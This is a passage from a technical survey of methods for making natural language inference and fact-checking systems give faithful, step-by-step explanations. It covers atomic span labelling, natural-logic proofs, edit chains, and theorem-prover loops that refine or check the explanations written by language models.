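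- If the premise entails every atom, the label is entailment.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The system splits the hypothesis at its noun phrases into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". The first three follow from the premise and the fourth doesn't, so the label is neutral. An ordinary proof can't justify a neutral label, but this method can at least identify the words responsible for it.

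No large NLI dataset labels individual spans, so Stacey and colleagues trained the system on whole-sentence labels. For each span *i*, a network reads the premise and that span, with the rest of the hypothesis hidden, and gives a score *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for contradiction. Part of the training penalty is

(maxᵢ *a*ᵢ − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the pair is a contradiction and 0 otherwise. This pushes at least one score up in every contradiction and all the scores down in other pairs. A second set of scores detects neutral spans in the same way. At test time, any score above 0.5 counts as a detection.

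Stacey and colleagues checked the spans that contained all the words e-SNLI's workers had highlighted. The system gave 84.75% of these spans the same label as the whole pair, or 88.29% if it had also trained on the highlights. Without the highlights, it tended to rely on longer spans, which it forms by joining neighbouring ones. Longer spans explain less, and a span that covered the entire hypothesis would make the system an ordinary classifier.

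Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, split the premise instead, using GPT-3 to list the facts it contains. One contradicting fact still makes the pair a contradiction, but now a single fact that entails the whole hypothesis is enough for entailment. Neutral is the default, so the only support for a neutral label is again the failure to find entailment or contradiction.

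These rules can't combine facts. One premise describes an album released in November 1992 that reached number 23 in the Australian chart, and the hypothesis is "The album hit number 23 in 1992". GPT-3's first list puts the date and the chart position in separate facts, and neither entails the hypothesis alone. The system therefore also asks for one fact written with the hypothesis in view, and GPT-3 puts both details into it. (Even this leaves a gap, since an album released in November could reach its peak in January.)

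Splitting the hypothesis causes the opposite problem. Suppose the premise is "A tall man stands beside a woman in a red coat" and the hypothesis is "A tall man wears a red coat". The premise includes a tall man and someone in a red coat, so both parts of the hypothesis pass although the whole doesn't follow.

### When every part has to pass

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) tested how well the rules work with existing classifiers. A trained model split the hypotheses in SNLI's test set into facts, and a classifier labeled each fact. One classifier, based on the transformer DeBERTa, scored 92.38% on whole sentences and 91.65% when the rules combined its labels for the facts. The scores of three other classifiers fell by similar amounts.

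The loss looks small partly because 89.2% of the hypotheses contain only one fact. For those, the rule just passes on the classifier's label and the explanation adds nothing. Huang's results for the 149 hypotheses with three facts show the difficulty better:

| How the system computes the label | Correct overall | Entailments found (of 29) | Contradictions found (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 77.85% | 6 | 44 |
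| Sum of probabilities | 82.55% | 13 | 38 |
| Whole sentence at once | 89.26% | 20 | 41 |

Under the strict rules, one mistaken fact is enough to lose an entailment. If a classifier recognised each entailed fact 90% of the time, independently, it would recognise all three only 73% of the time. The actual result, 6 of 29 entailments found, corresponds to about 59% per fact. The same strictness makes contradictions easy to find, but 18 of the 62 pairs labeled as contradictions were not contradictions.

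Huang's main results therefore use a softer rule, which adds up each label's probability over all the facts and picks the largest total. This is still a fixed rule, but it no longer matches the logic. Consider Huang's example of men in a courtyard, some reading books and others talking. The hypothesis says that men are throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard. With invented probabilities, the totals could be:

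| Fact | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men are throwing books. | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Men are talking outside. | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Men are in a courtyard. | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The softer rule returns "entailment", although the classifier assigns a high probability to one of the facts being false. The table of probabilities would still faithfully show how the system got its label, but it wouldn't be a good argument for that label.

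### Turning a claim into its evidence

ProoFVer checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. A language model divides the claim into spans, matches each with a span of the evidence, and names the logical relation between them. Natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on sentences without translating them into formulas, supplies the relations. If *x* is the set of things the evidence span describes, *y* the set the claim span describes, and *U* the set of everything, the relations that ProoFVer uses are:

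| Relation | Definition | Example (evidence, claim) | Effect on a claim supported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | two names for one person | still supported |
| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | dog, animal | still supported |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | animal, dog | not enough information |
| Alternation | no overlap, but together less than *U* | novel, short story | refuted |
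| Negation | no overlap, and together all of *U* | a novel, not a novel | refuted |
| Independence | anything else | attracting, feeds | not enough information |

A finite automaton, which is a small table of states and the moves between them, reads the relations in order. Krishna and colleagues work through a claim that something is a short story, checked against evidence that it is a novel. The automaton starts at "supported" and stays there after the first pair of spans, which are equivalent. The second pair, "short story" and "novel", is an alternation, so the automaton moves to "refuted". The last pair is equivalent, so the verdict remains "refuted".

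The automaton computes the label only from the relations, so its mistakes are easy to trace. For example, one claim is that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, when according to the evidence it is both. ProoFVer correctly marks a negation at "neither a drama", which moves the automaton to "refuted". It then marks another at "nor comedy", which moves the automaton back to "supported". Each relation is reasonable by itself, so the error comes from the rule that combines them.

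In another case, the network makes the error. The claim is that the song "Hot Right Now" is "mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh, but according to the evidence it is his single. ProoFVer marks the middle spans as forward entailment and returns "supported". When Krishna and colleagues deleted "mistakenly", the relations stayed the same, so the network had evidently ignored the word. The proof is invalid, but it shows where the wrong verdict came from.

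Krishna and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict the system's verdicts. The participants were right 81.67% of the time when they saw the proofs and 69.44% when they saw only the retrieved evidence. They didn't know about the automaton, and the relations appeared as ordinary English phrases. Anyone who knew the automaton's rule could have predicted every verdict from the proofs, so the experiment tests whether the proofs are readable, not whether they are faithful.

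### Editing the premise into the hypothesis

*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set relations with ordinary NLI labels. A language model rewrites the premise step by step, replacing, removing or inserting a few words each time, until it becomes the hypothesis. An existing NLI classifier labels each step. The final label is entailment if every step is an entailment. Otherwise, it is the first label that is not entailment.

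The frisbee proof fits this format well. "Dog" becomes "animal", "frisbee" becomes "plastic toy", "in the snow" becomes "in cold weather", and "jumping for" becomes "playing with". If the classifier labeled the first three edits as entailment and the last one as neutral, the rules would label the pair neutral, and a reader could see which edit led to that label.

Negru and colleagues write that the explanations are "guaranteed to be faithful" because the system builds them from the edits. But different edits can lead to different labels for the same pair. A direct change from "dog" to "animal" is an entailment. If the model instead went from "dog" to "cat" and then to "animal", the first step would be a contradiction, and the system would label the whole pair a contradiction too.

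In a similar example from Negru and colleagues, the premise describes a dog standing on green grass, and the hypothesis says that a dog is standing outside. The model removed the grass before it added "outside", so the classifier could no longer connect the two and labeled the addition neutral. The faulty explanation was still faithful in their sense, since the label did come from those edits, but the pair was labeled neutral only because the model removed the grass first. They reduced such cases by dropping training examples with overly short intermediate sentences.

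Negru and colleagues examined 20 errors on SICK, a dataset of simple, rule-generated sentence pairs, and 20 on MNLI. Faulty edits caused 45% of the errors on SICK and 20% on MNLI, while the classifier caused 45% and 50%, respectively. Most of the remaining errors came from a preliminary step that puts passive sentences into the active voice. Negru and colleagues find this encouraging because each kind of error comes from a component that could be improved.

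### Keeping only what the model affirms

Entailer, the question-answering system by Tafjord and colleagues, works backwards from possible answers. It turns each answer into a statement and generates premises that might entail it. It then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the step is valid, and discards the step if any of these scores is below 0.5. The score of a step is the product

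score = *s*(premise 1) × *s*(premise 2) × … × *s*(step)

For example, the model gave an uncertain score to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high scores to the claims that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. With invented scores of 0.98 and 0.97 for these premises and 0.95 for the step, the proof scores about 0.90. The program tries to prove each premise in the same way, but keeps the further proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct score for that premise. It then picks the answer with the highest-scoring proof. It requires at least one proof step for every answer, even when the model already has high confidence without one.

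The checks are necessary because the generator will produce a proof for any statement, even a false one. Before Tafjord and colleagues added them, an early version supported "A rabbit has six legs" with "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". This is not a fault in itself, because the program needs a proof of every candidate answer, and the model's checks of the premises and steps are supposed to eliminate the bad ones.

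People judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of the explanations by Macaw, a question-answering system that writes explanations without Entailer's checks. The comparison used 100 correctly answered questions, so it doesn't cover wrong answers. The figures also measure the quality of the arguments rather than how well they describe each system's decisions. Macaw's weaker explanations could in principle describe its decisions better, although nothing in its design makes this likely.

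Tafjord and colleagues also looked at 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the model answered correctly without a proof. In about a fifth of these, the proof was nearly circular because a premise restated the answer. When the model scores such a premise, it is in effect scoring the answer directly, so the rule computes the final score from a proof that adds almost nothing to the direct judgement it was meant to replace.

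They also tried choosing the direct answer or the proof, whichever had higher confidence. This did not significantly improve accuracy, and it removed the guarantee of faithfulness. The chosen answer was not the one with the best proof for 16.8% of the questions in one dataset and 14.2% in the other.

### Facts from outside the model

A third of those 51 errors came from false premises that the model accepted, such as that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water. To avoid accepting false premises, *NELLIE*, by Weir, Clark and Van Durme, requires every proof to end in facts from a human-written collection. Their main collection has about 9,000 statements about science.

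To prove a statement, NELLIE first looks for a fact that entails it. If it finds none, a language model splits the statement into two simpler ones, and the program tries to prove each. Sometimes the program starts from a retrieved fact and generates only the missing half. Trained entailment models filter the steps, and the lowest score in a proof becomes the proof's score. The program compares the best proofs for the different answers and gives no answer if it finds no proof.

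NELLIE answered 71.4% of EntailmentBank questions correctly. Entailer scored 48.7% with a model of the same size and 73.2% with a much larger one. Most of NELLIE's errors occurred because it found no proof of the correct answer.

A proof can use true facts and still contain a bad inference. NELLIE concluded that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem, reasoning that planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. The researchers accepted 39 of 50 proofs of correct answers. Most of the other 11 left something out at one step.

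An experiment with a different set of questions gives some evidence that the facts affect NELLIE's answers. These questions need everyday facts that the science collection lacks. When the researchers added such facts, NELLIE's accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points, and it proved more of the correct answers. This intervention is useful because it changes the system's knowledge without changing the question. For a particular answer, one could remove a cited fact and check whether NELLIE finds another proof.

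### Inside a single judgement

The guarantee in all these designs covers only the step from the judgements to the final answer, not the judgements themselves. If MorphNLI used the counting classifier, which returns "entailment" whenever two sentences share at least two words, almost every step would count as an entailment, even one from "dog" to "robot", because each edit changes only a few words. The system would label nearly every pair of ordinary sentences as an entailment and show a series of edits for each, and these explanations would still be faithful by the designers' definition.

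Real classifiers are better than this but have similar weaknesses. A classifier might label "is not taking money" a contradiction of the premise because it contains "not". The explanation would correctly identify the span that decided the label but give the reader the wrong idea of why it did.

Stacey and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, writing that each judgement of a span is "no more interpretable than a standard neural network" and that clues in particular words may still influence it. They defend the design as a balance between a network's accuracy and a clear explanation. Their system also exposes some biases that a whole-sentence classifier would hide. For example, it sometimes treated "a man" as entailed when the premise mentioned only a tattooed basketball player, an error that is easy to notice because "a man" has its own label.

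Smaller judgements help too, because they leave less room for the result to depend on something unexpected. A network that reads only "carrying a surfboard" can't base its judgement on the length of the hypothesis. But someone still has to decide when a step is small enough to need no explanation. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, objects that each step of an EntailmentBank tree is itself a small NLI problem, with a label but no account of how the conclusion follows.

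Abzianidze proposes using the semantic tableau, a method from formal logic, which breaks statements down by named rules. To prove an entailment, it assumes that the premise is true and the hypothesis false, then tries to describe a situation in which this could happen. In one example, the premise says that drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease work best when given early, and the hypothesis is that drugs are used to treat the disease. The proof goes as follows:

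1. Assume that the premise is true and that no drug treats Alzheimer's.
2. Take a drug *d* that slows down or halts the disease.
3. Consider the two possibilities separately: either *d* slows it down, or *d* halts it.
4. By the assumption in line 1, *d* doesn't treat the disease in either case.
5. Slowing down a disease is a way of treating it, and so is halting it, so both possibilities are contradictory.

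The premise entails the hypothesis because no counterexample is possible. Every line names the rule and the earlier lines it uses, so no step from one line to the next depends on a network's hidden judgement. The proof still needs a source for the fact that slowing down a disease counts as treating it.

LangPro, Abzianidze's theorem prover, finds such proofs automatically. On SICK it labels 84% of the pairs correctly, and when it finds a proof of entailment or contradiction, that label is right 94% of the time. However, SICK's sentences are simple. Abzianidze considered it realistic to obtain proofs for at least 20,000 of the more than a million pairs in existing NLI datasets. Neutral pairs still have no proof of their own.

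### Choosing steps to suit a label

Another problem is that the steps could depend on a label the network has already predicted. In ProoFVer and MorphNLI, the network reads both texts before it writes anything. It could predict a label from clues in the hypothesis and then produce relations or edits that lead the rule to that label.

Training somewhat encourages the networks to do this. Krishna and colleagues had no human-written proofs, so they generated relations automatically and discarded any sequence that didn't lead to the correct verdict. Negru and colleagues also kept only edits that produced the correct label. They argue that such edits are more likely to be good, and their first look at the data supported this. Filtering this way is a sensible way to collect good examples, but it also trains the network to write whatever leads to the right answer.

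Designs differ in how much freedom they leave to fit the steps to a label. In the 2022 system by Stacey and colleagues, an ordinary grammar program splits the hypothesis into atoms without access to the premise, so it can't tailor them to a label. In their later system, GPT-3 is given the hypothesis and writes one fact. Stacey and colleagues left these facts out of training so that the classifier couldn't learn to predict the label from their wording. GPT-3 could still slant the fact towards an answer at test time, and these facts account for just under half of the system's improvement over a simpler version.

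NELLIE's generator can't invent the facts at the ends of its proofs, which removes one way of forcing an answer. However, the models that filter its steps also take the question as input, so the question could affect which steps they accept.

The experiments on ProoFVer come closest to testing the generator. On Symmetric FEVER, a set of claims and evidence designed so that the claim alone doesn't reveal the verdict, ProoFVer scored 81.70%, against 68.49% for the best ordinary classifier. ProoFVer apparently relied less on clues in the claim. Once all the systems had trained on similar examples, though, the difference almost disappeared (85.88% against 85.45%).

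Another result counts against the suspicion that ProoFVer decides first and then fills in the relations. Krishna and colleagues normally chose between possible sequences of relations for the training data using records of how annotators had altered each claim. When they instead chose arbitrarily among the sequences that led to the correct verdict, accuracy fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. The verdicts in the training data hadn't changed, so a generator that picked a verdict first and then wrote any sequence leading to it should have lost much less accuracy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because inconsistent training examples could reduce that kind of generator's accuracy too.

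They also restricted the generator by fixing the claim spans in advance and offering it only a few evidence spans for each. Accuracy fell by less than three points, to 77.42%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on choosing spans freely. The generator still chose the relations, which are the automaton's only input.

A more direct test would be to give the system several reasonable routes from the premise to the hypothesis and check whether the label stays the same. Researchers could also hide the hypothesis from the part of the system that judges each step. If the labels depended strongly on the route, or on information that a step doesn't contain, a reader would have little reason to treat the steps as the real grounds for the label.

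### What the rules cost in accuracy

The loss of accuracy is often small, and sometimes there is a gain:

| System | Test | Ordinary model | With fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis spans (Stacey and colleagues, 2022) | SNLI | 90.77% | 90.33% |
| Premise facts (Stacey and colleagues, 2023) | ANLI | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| ProoFVer | FEVER | 75.96% | 79.25% |
| MorphNLI, trained on MNLI | MNLI | 89.91% | 85.01% |
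| MorphNLI, trained on SICK | MNLI | 53.00% | 58.29% |
| Entailer | OpenBookQA | 75.2% | 75.2% |

The FEVER row compares ProoFVer with a different model that used the same retrieved evidence. The MorphNLI rows show where the step-labeling classifier was trained. Earlier attempts to apply logic to SNLI had lost 3 to 10 points, so the 2022 system was a clear improvement.

Negru and colleagues suggest that small steps give a classifier less opportunity to rely on patterns it learned from one dataset. This would explain why MorphNLI helps on unfamiliar data and hurts on familiar data. But not every design behaves this way. The system that splits premises into facts beat the ordinary model on ANLI, which it was trained on, but did worse on two of three unfamiliar datasets, including RTE, where it scored 80.8% and the ordinary model scored 85.0%.

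### A different system, with its own reasons

MorphNLI can use any existing classifier, but its edits don't reliably explain the decisions that classifier makes on whole pairs, because the edits can lead to a different label. On MNLI, the same kind of classifier scored 89.91% when it read whole pairs and 85.01% when it labeled the edits, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 4.9% of the pairs. With GPT-4o in place of the classifier, the scores were 83.58% and 73.55%, and the disagreement was at least 10%.

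Agreement between the labels wouldn't show that the proof explains the classifier's decision either, because the same network can use different information when it labels the whole pair than when it labels the edits. Negru and colleagues examined an MNLI pair about reminiscing over childhood, using a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. For the whole pair, the classifier relied on words such as "go", "it" and "were", and wrongly predicted "neutral". For the edits, it relied on words such as "reminisce" and "fond", and labeled every step an entailment.

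The edits therefore explain the combined system's answer. They would misdescribe the classifier's answer to the whole pair, even though one network produced both answers. Someone who can choose between the systems may well prefer the one that shows its steps, but explaining a label that an ordinary classifier has already given still requires evidence about that classifier.

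## What does checking the steps with a theorem prover establish?

Most systems with fixed rules still rely on a neural network to check each step. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formulas by the rules of logic, could do this instead. But it can't process English, so it depends on *autoformalisation*, the machine translation of sentences into formulas. The prover's result applies to the original sentences only if the translation is correct.

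### From a sentence to a formula

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, give an example from e-SNLI. The premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the human explanation is "A violin is an instrument". Without the smile and the background, the formulas are:

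- premise: Playing(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Woman(*x*) ∧ Patient(*e*, *y*) ∧ Violin(*y*)
- explanation: ∀*x* (Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*))
- hypothesis: ∃*e*, *x*, *y* (Playing(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Woman(*x*) ∧ Patient(*e*, *y*) ∧ Instrument(*y*))

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The letter *e* stands for the event of playing, while Agent and Patient identify who plays and what she plays. The prover applies the explanation to *y*, infers that *y* is an instrument, and can then prove the hypothesis. Without the explanation the proof would fail, because the prover treats "Violin" as a name with no further meaning. A prover has no background knowledge, so an explanation must state every fact the inference uses, including those obvious to any reader.

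### Prove, fail, rewrite

Human explanations often leave such facts out. Quan and colleagues' program, Explanation-Refiner, uses a prover to find the gaps and a language model to fill them:

1. The language model translates the premise, hypothesis and explanation, and corrects any formulas that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL rejects as malformed.
2. It drafts a proof, which Isabelle tries to carry out.
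3. If the proof succeeds, the program accepts the explanation as valid.
4. If a step fails, the language model receives the failed step and the sentences involved, and rewrites the explanation. The program then starts again, up to ten times.

With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree. QASC's science questions typically need two facts, while a WorldTree explanation can have 16 sentences.

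Many of the human explanations failed at first because their formulas were malformed, so the low starting figures don't show that most of the explanations were bad. The measured validity of an explanation depends heavily on which model translates it. Llama2-70b, an older model, successfully refined only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations by itself, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translating and Llama2 did everything else.

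In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved the translation by having the language model work out each sentence's grammar first. They also gave the model more detailed feedback on failed proofs. With DeepSeek-V3, their new program, Faithful-Refiner, reached 95% on e-SNLI, 90% on QASC and 73% on WorldTree.

One of their examples shows the loop working well. The hypothesis is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. In the explanation, some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins. The proof failed because nothing connected envelopes with coatings. The language model supplied the connection by adding, correctly, that an envelope can be considered a type of coating.

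Long explanations remained difficult, since one mistranslated sentence can make a whole proof fail and rewriting everything can damage the parts that worked. In *Decompose-and-Formalise*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) therefore check and repair each explanation one part at a time. Their program, LLM-TP Tree, has a language model arrange the premises and some intermediate conclusions into a tree. The program splits each sentence into short statements and translates those. The prover then checks the tree from the bottom up, and when a step fails, the language model rewrites only the sentences involved. The table gives the share of 150 EntailmentBank explanations that the prover accepted.

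| Language model | LLM-TP Tree, at first | LLM-TP Tree, after refinement | Faithful-Refiner, after refinement | Explanation-Refiner, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.33% | 70.00% | 44.00% | 26.67% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18.00% | 74.00% | 47.33% | 23.33% |
| Grok-4 fast | 16.67% | 68.67% | 46.00% | 13.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.00% | 71.33% | 48.00% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3-Max | 22.67% | 78.67% | 52.00% | 28.00% |

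EntailmentBank's annotators chose facts that they judged sufficient to establish each hypothesis, but about four in five explanations still failed the prover's check at first. Some of these failures must be translation errors, and others probably occurred because a careful person accepts conclusions that a prover cannot derive from the stated facts alone. Without sentence splitting, GPT-4o's final success rate fell from 70.00% to 53.33%.

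### Rosa's father and the traffic

Quan and colleagues illustrate LLM-TP Tree with a story about a woman called Rosa. Her father, Jose, is a building contractor, and the hypothesis is that she is the daughter of someone who oversees traffic. The premises also mention her birthplace and Jose's wife, but the proof doesn't use them. With the wording shortened, the repaired proof is:

| No. | Sentence | Status | Follows from |
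|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa is the daughter of a building contractor, Jose. | premise | – |
| 2 | A building contractor oversees a construction site. | premise | – |
| 3 | Jose is a person. | added in refinement | – |
| 4 | Rosa is the daughter of someone who oversees a construction site. | inferred | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Anyone who oversees a construction site also oversees traffic. | added in refinement | – |
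| 6 | Rosa is the daughter of someone who oversees traffic. | hypothesis, inferred | 4, 5 |

The prover first rejected line 4 because nothing stated that Jose was a person. Adding line 3 fixed this harmlessly. The prover then rejected line 6 because construction sites and traffic are different things, so the language model added line 5. Every step now passes, but line 5 is false as a general rule, and without it most readers would call the pair neutral.

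The prover has no means of noticing this, because it treats line 5 as given. It certifies that the hypothesis is true if lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 are true. A premise that closes the gap always exists, because for any *P* and *H*,

*P*, (*P* → *H*) ⊢ *H*

A successful repair is therefore no evidence that the original premises entail the hypothesis. If asked for a contradiction instead, the language model could add the premise that neither of Rosa's parents oversees traffic, and the prover would accept that proof too.

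False additions seem to be rare when the hypothesis is true. In the 2024 study, people found no factual errors in the refined explanations for e-SNLI and WorldTree. About 2% of those for QASC contained an error, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false for snakes. But when a hypothesis is true, there are usually true reasons for the language model to find. The refinement experiments in *Decompose-and-Formalise* cover only problems whose hypothesis can be proved or disproved, so they don't show how often the program would invent a proof for a neutral pair.

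The repair can also discard a model's reasons for the label we want to explain. Suppose a classifier labels the Rosa pair "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats most of its words from the premises, and an accurate explanation says so. The prover would find no proof in that explanation, and the loop would replace it with something like lines 3 and 5. The new explanation would be valid but would misdescribe how the classifier chose its label. The language model revises the explanation to pass the prover, and no step in the loop checks it against the classifier. The explanations in the 2024 and 2025 experiments came from human-annotated datasets, so there were no classifier's reasons to preserve.

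Refinement can also change the shape of an argument. When the annotators' tree was five levels deep, Explanation-Refiner's successful proofs on EntailmentBank averaged about three levels. LLM-TP Tree's averaged 4.8, so local repair keeps much more of the original structure. Faithful-Refiner drops every sentence that the finished proof doesn't use. This makes the argument tidier, but a classifier might have relied on one of those sentences.

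### Keeping the model's own steps

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, leave the model's steps as they are. Their method, Hybrid Reasoning, has three stages:

1. A language model writes a list of steps, each citing premises or earlier steps, and then a verdict of true, false or uncertain. These correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.
2. A prover checks each step by itself, using only the sentences that the step cites. Steps that fail are set aside, and nothing rewrites them.
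3. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its negation, from the premises and the steps that passed. Verdicts of true or false stay as they are.

The tests covered five recent language models and four datasets. Three of the datasets, ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProverQA, are open-world, meaning that a statement counts as uncertain if it can be neither proved nor disproved. Experts wrote FOLIO in fairly natural English, and ProverQA's hard problems need six to nine steps. On these three datasets, the models wrote 4.4 steps per problem on average, and 93% of the steps passed.

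| Dataset | Steps that passed | "Uncertain" on problems with a definite answer | Verdict correct, some steps passed | Verdict correct, all steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 85% | 19.7% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| ProofWriter | 95% | 18.7% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| ProverQA | 95% | 47.4% | 57.1% | 65.3% |

The accuracy figures are for the models' own verdicts, before the prover changed any. The models rarely chose the opposite of the right answer (at most 3.1% of problems with a definite answer), but they often answered "uncertain". In one ProofWriter problem, the question is whether Bob is green. Bob is cold and red, and the rules imply in turn that he is smart, furry, big, kind and not green. Grok 4.3 validly derived that Bob is smart, but then stopped and wrongly answered "uncertain" because it found no connection between Bob and being green.

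The prover changed Bob's label to "false", and it could have done so from the premises alone, without Grok's step. This was typical of the third stage, which raised average accuracy from 82.3% to 88.4% on FOLIO and from 65.0% to 78.8% on ProverQA. When Canoğlu and Qara gave the prover only the original premises, accuracy still reached 86.9% and 77.0%, so most of the gain came from the prover's own search and the rest from the model's validated steps.

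The last two columns of the table show that a prover can indicate how far to trust a verdict even when the right answer is unknown. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the verdicts depended on the steps, because problems in short, plain sentences are probably easier both to translate and to answer, which would produce the same pattern. The signal is also weak on the hardest problems. On ProverQA, every step passed in 71% of the trees that ended in a needless "uncertain" and 75% of those that ended in a correct "true" or "false". The two groups of trees differed much more in length (4.9 steps against 8.7).

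A step that fails the prover's check may still describe the model's reason. One FOLIO problem states that Beijing is in northern China and asks whether it is in southern China. The dataset's answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a place being in both regions, though DeepSeek, GPT or any ordinary reader might say no. The model answered "false", and the prover rejected its step from "northern" to "not southern". That step may well accurately explain the model's answer, but an explanation limited to validated steps would omit it.

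A step can also pass when it relies on a rejected one, because each check assumes the cited sentences are true. In another FOLIO problem, the prover rejected two steps that made the unstated assumption that Subway is a restaurant, but accepted later steps that cited them. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps relied on a rejected step.

Canoğlu and Qara say they do not assume that validated steps are "faithful explanations of the model's internal reasoning". They treat a pass as agreement between the language model and the prover under one formal translation.

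### When the formulas mean something else

Provers catch malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning. *Decompose-and-Formalise* includes a logical translation of the sentence that melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by adding heat. The formula uses "for every" where it needs "there is", so it implies that if anything melts, everything is both solid and liquid. A prover would still accept it as a premise because it is well-formed.

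Splitting a sentence can also lose the link between its parts, as it did with the tall man and the red coat. LLM-TP Tree divides line 4 of the Rosa proof into "Rosa is the daughter of a person" and a statement that the person oversees a construction site. The prover checks the two separately, so the translation has to record that both are about the same person.

Better translation has made such errors less common. In a sample of 200 translations, Quan and colleagues counted wrong implications, wrong quantifiers ("for every" or "there is") and mixed-up variables. On EntailmentBank, each kind occurred in 3% to 5% of LLM-TP Tree's translations, compared with 26% to 37% of Explanation-Refiner's.

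However, a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee better translations. When Quan and colleagues removed Faithful-Refiner's quantifier check, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate on QASC rose from 90% to 93%, but the share of translations with quantifier errors also rose, by ten percentage points.

Contradictory formulas are the most extreme case, because anything follows from them. If *A* and ¬*A* are both given, *A* yields "*A* or *B*", and that together with ¬*A* yields *B*, whatever *B* is. Canoğlu and Qara describe a ProverQA problem about whether a woman called Michelle is creative. One rule is that anyone who *either* thinks outside the box *or* brings joy to adults can express themselves, where "or" means exactly one of the two. Michelle does both, so the rule doesn't apply to her, and another premise says that she can't express herself. In the translation, the rule became "at least one", which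 made her both able and unable to express herself. The prover therefore proved that she is creative, and the label became "true" instead of the correct "false".

Of the 378 labels the prover changed, 69 rested on contradictory formulas. In 41 of these the new label was wrong, and in the other 28 it was right only because the program tries to prove the hypothesis before its negation and the answer happened to be "true". Keeping the original label in such cases would have raised the share of correct changes on ProverQA from 78.4% to 96.4%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points because the accidentally correct changes would also have been lost.

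Faithful-Refiner tests for contradictory premises by replacing the hypothesis with "False", a statement that can never hold, and running the prover. If the prover finds a proof, the premises contradict each other, and the language model has to revise them. This test would have caught the contradiction in Michelle's case, but it can't detect the false rule about traffic, because that rule doesn't contradict the other premises.

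### Checking the translation itself

Quan and colleagues check for lost meaning by turning each formula back into English with fixed rules and measuring how similar the result is to the original sentence. For "The boy is inside of the building", a good formula scores 0.93, and one that omits the building still scores 0.81. LLM-TP Tree averages 0.82 on EntailmentBank. Awkward wording also lowers the score, so this average doesn't mean that every formula has lost meaning, but the measure is too coarse to rule out losses as large as the missing building.

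Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, used language models as judges instead. On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of their program's final translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted and, according to a judge, true to the source. The 63.3% figure is uncertain because this judge agreed with human annotators only 70.2% of the time. In a human-annotated sample, refinement corrected 16% of the translations but made another 8% incorrect, raising the share that were correct from 44% to 52%.

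Xu and colleagues traced how a correct translation becomes wrong. A check must wrongly reject the translation, exposing it to revision, and the other checks must then miss the error in the revision. In one e-SNLI problem, a revision meant to repair the inference added an assumption that someone was human, which the source didn't state, and no judge objected. On their mathematics datasets, the program sometimes kept a harmful revision despite a judge's warning, because its rules prioritized progress with the prover. A loop that rewards proofs can therefore distort the translation as well as add false facts to the explanation.

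*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations with a program instead of a language model's judgment. The program derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar and accepts a translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student saw a teacher" can mean that all the students saw the same teacher or that each saw some teacher, and the program accepts a formula for either meaning. It gives no answer if it can't complete its search or doesn't support a construction.

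When the system did answer, its judgements were almost always right, and the reasoning problems that passed through it were all solved correctly. The tests used three synthetic datasets and a set of deliberately difficult sentences. The system might have to abstain more often on photograph captions.

Even a perfect translation check leaves some doubt about whether the proof explains the classifier's decision. If a sentence has two meanings, the proof may use one while the classifier's label depends on the other.

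### What a pass tells us about the model

A passed check supports a label, provided the translation is right and the added facts are true. By itself, it isn't evidence of why a model gave that label, because a valid proof can also accompany the counting classifier's label.

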